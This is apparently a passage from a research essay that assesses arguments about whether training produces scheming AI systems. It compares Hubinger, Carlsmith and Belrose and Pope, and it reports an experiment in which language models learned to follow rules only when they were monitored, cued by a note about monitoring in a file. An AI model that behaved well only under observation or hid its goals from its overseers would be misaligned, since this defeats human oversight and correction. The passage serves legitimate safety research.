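Hubinger's count still depends on a goal that can vary while the rest of the network stays the same. Belrose and Pope think training would rarely build a network like that. A network that could pursue any goal would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its current tasks, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for those tasks. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for one job than by combining reusable parts. Belrose and Pope prefer to treat goals as descriptions of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and people attribute a goal to it when the goal summarizes those habits well.

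They also argue that a network could contain an explicit objective without pursuing it in any broad sense. Suppose a hospital's planning software asks a language model for many possible operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With more plans to choose from, the software would find ones that exploit mistakes in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room repeatedly without ever operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing administrators into cancelling operations.

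Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. A person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them there. An AI system that plans as people do would have goals in a fairly strong sense. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if a system's goals were only a summary of its habits.

A system could plan this way without having a clean slot, and Carlsmith himself doubts that a schemer would differ from another network only in its goal. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and when to stop behaving well. Hubinger thinks this takes extra time but no extra description, because the network reasons as it runs and needn't store the results in its weights. That is plausible if its general planning ability is enough. But if scheming needs more than 50 bits of its own machinery, this outweighs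 the entire advantage Carlsmith estimates.

### Results of the tests

| Test | Passes | Fails | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | The 50-bit estimate doesn't need an infinite system | Arguments from an unlimited search over programs | Whether the odds settle as networks grow |
| Difference-makers | Good behaviour in training doesn't reveal the goal, whatever the training method | Assuming without evidence that the method has no effect on the goal | How much gradient descent changes the odds between goals |
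| Random sampling | Small networks with plenty of clean data mostly give the sampled answers | Predictions from very little data or partly random labels | Whether sampled and trained networks would have the same goals |
| Measure of simplicity | Small networks favour compressible functions | Program length as a measure for every function | The right measure and slope for goals |
| Restored features | The intended goal and a scheming goal can earn the same reward | Treating the final data and reward as enough to settle the goal | How often ordinary training gives models traits that lead to scheming |
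| Agreement | Hubinger reaches the same conclusion with strong and weak path dependence | The conclusion doesn't follow if familiar characters supply most motives | Whether models would scheme without having read about it |

Some arguments for scheming assume an unlimited search for the shortest program that produces the right outputs. That program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve, work out that they are in a simulation, and produce the right outputs as part of a plan to escape. Carlsmith doubts that such arguments deserve much weight, if any, and his doubt is supported by cases where assuming unlimited computation led to wrong conclusions about finite learners. The 50-bit estimate avoids this problem, but its odds don't approach a fixed value as networks grow. Every doubling of the number of concepts adds a bit to the average pointer, which doubles the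 odds at a slope of 1. We therefore have to specify the number of concepts when making a claim about "large networks".

The choice between the intended goal and a scheming one resembles the choice between colour and texture in the fruit example, because in each case both options fit the training data. Hubinger describes a similar real experiment, in which networks learned to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colours were swapped, the networks always classified by colour. This shows that training can consistently favour one of two rules that fit equally well. But the experiment used only gradient descent, so it can't show whether the result came from the prior or the search. No experiment has made this comparison for goals.

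Carlsmith also suspects that the theoretical upper limit on probability is close to trivial, and finds experiments with an independent measure, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, more informative. Another measure gives quite different odds, as a formula in Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, makes clear. They compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one. After n training examples, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

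n·(ℓ_aligned − ℓ_simple) + (λ_aligned − λ_simple)·log n,

where ℓ is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory. If the simple solution has a slightly higher loss, it is more probable at first, but enough data will reverse this. With a difference of 0.001 in loss and 10 in complexity, the reversal comes at about 117,000 examples.

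A schemer that behaves perfectly has no extra loss, though, so the first term is zero and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. Suppose the intended goal constrains 50 more weights than the schemer's goal does, and each has to be set more precisely as the data accumulate. The difference in λ is then 25, and with a million examples the odds are 10^150 to 1. If each weight only has to have the right sign, the odds are 2^50, or about 10^15, to 1. So the bit count in Carlsmith's estimate doesn't determine the odds on its own, even for an exact Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that gradient descent may not follow this formula, and that a full theory would also have to cover reinforcement learning.

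Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, studied reinforcement learning in which two policies, "always comply" and "comply when watched", earned the same reward. They rewarded language models for following company rules that were bad for some users, such as selling people a more expensive plan than they needed. The policies earned the same reward because every training session was monitored and the models could find this out. The researchers had earlier trained one model to value helping people and to see rules as a means to an end. Before reinforcement learning, it complied 1 to 18 percentage points more often when it was watched, depending on the task. Afterwards, the average gap was 43 to 95 points. On two of the three tasks, a comparison model without these traits did not learn to make its compliance depend on being watched.

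The reward was the same for both models, so what they learned must have depended on what they were like beforehand. A simplicity prior could allow for this by measuring description length relative to the starting model, but a single ranking of goals by length could not. The comparison model had also received much less fine-tuning, which may account for some of the difference. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits they expected to lead to this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a schemer.

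The result also weakens one of Belrose and Pope's arguments against scheming. They point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer has to behave very differently in response to subtle cues. In these experiments, a short period of reinforcement learning was enough for models to change their behaviour when a file contained a note about monitoring.

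If goal slots don't exist, Hubinger's arguments for strong and weak path dependence fail together, since both rely on them.

### Scheming without the simplicity argument

The simplicity argument is therefore a weak reason to expect schemers, but its weakness isn't evidence that schemers are rare. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, because they think nearly all the arguments for scheming depend on indifference. Carlsmith replies that they leave out arguments about the path training takes. For example, a network might acquire a long-term goal early in training for unrelated reasons, and later behave well to protect that goal. This could happen even if the goal wasn't especially simple. Developers' tests could also remove other misaligned systems and leave the schemers, and a model could learn to scheme from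 characters in its training text.

A probability as low as 0.1% needs positive evidence that training doesn't produce schemers by any of these routes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a much wider range for the path to deceptive alignment, its term for much the same danger, from very unlikely to plausible depending on the model's inductive biases and how people deploy it.
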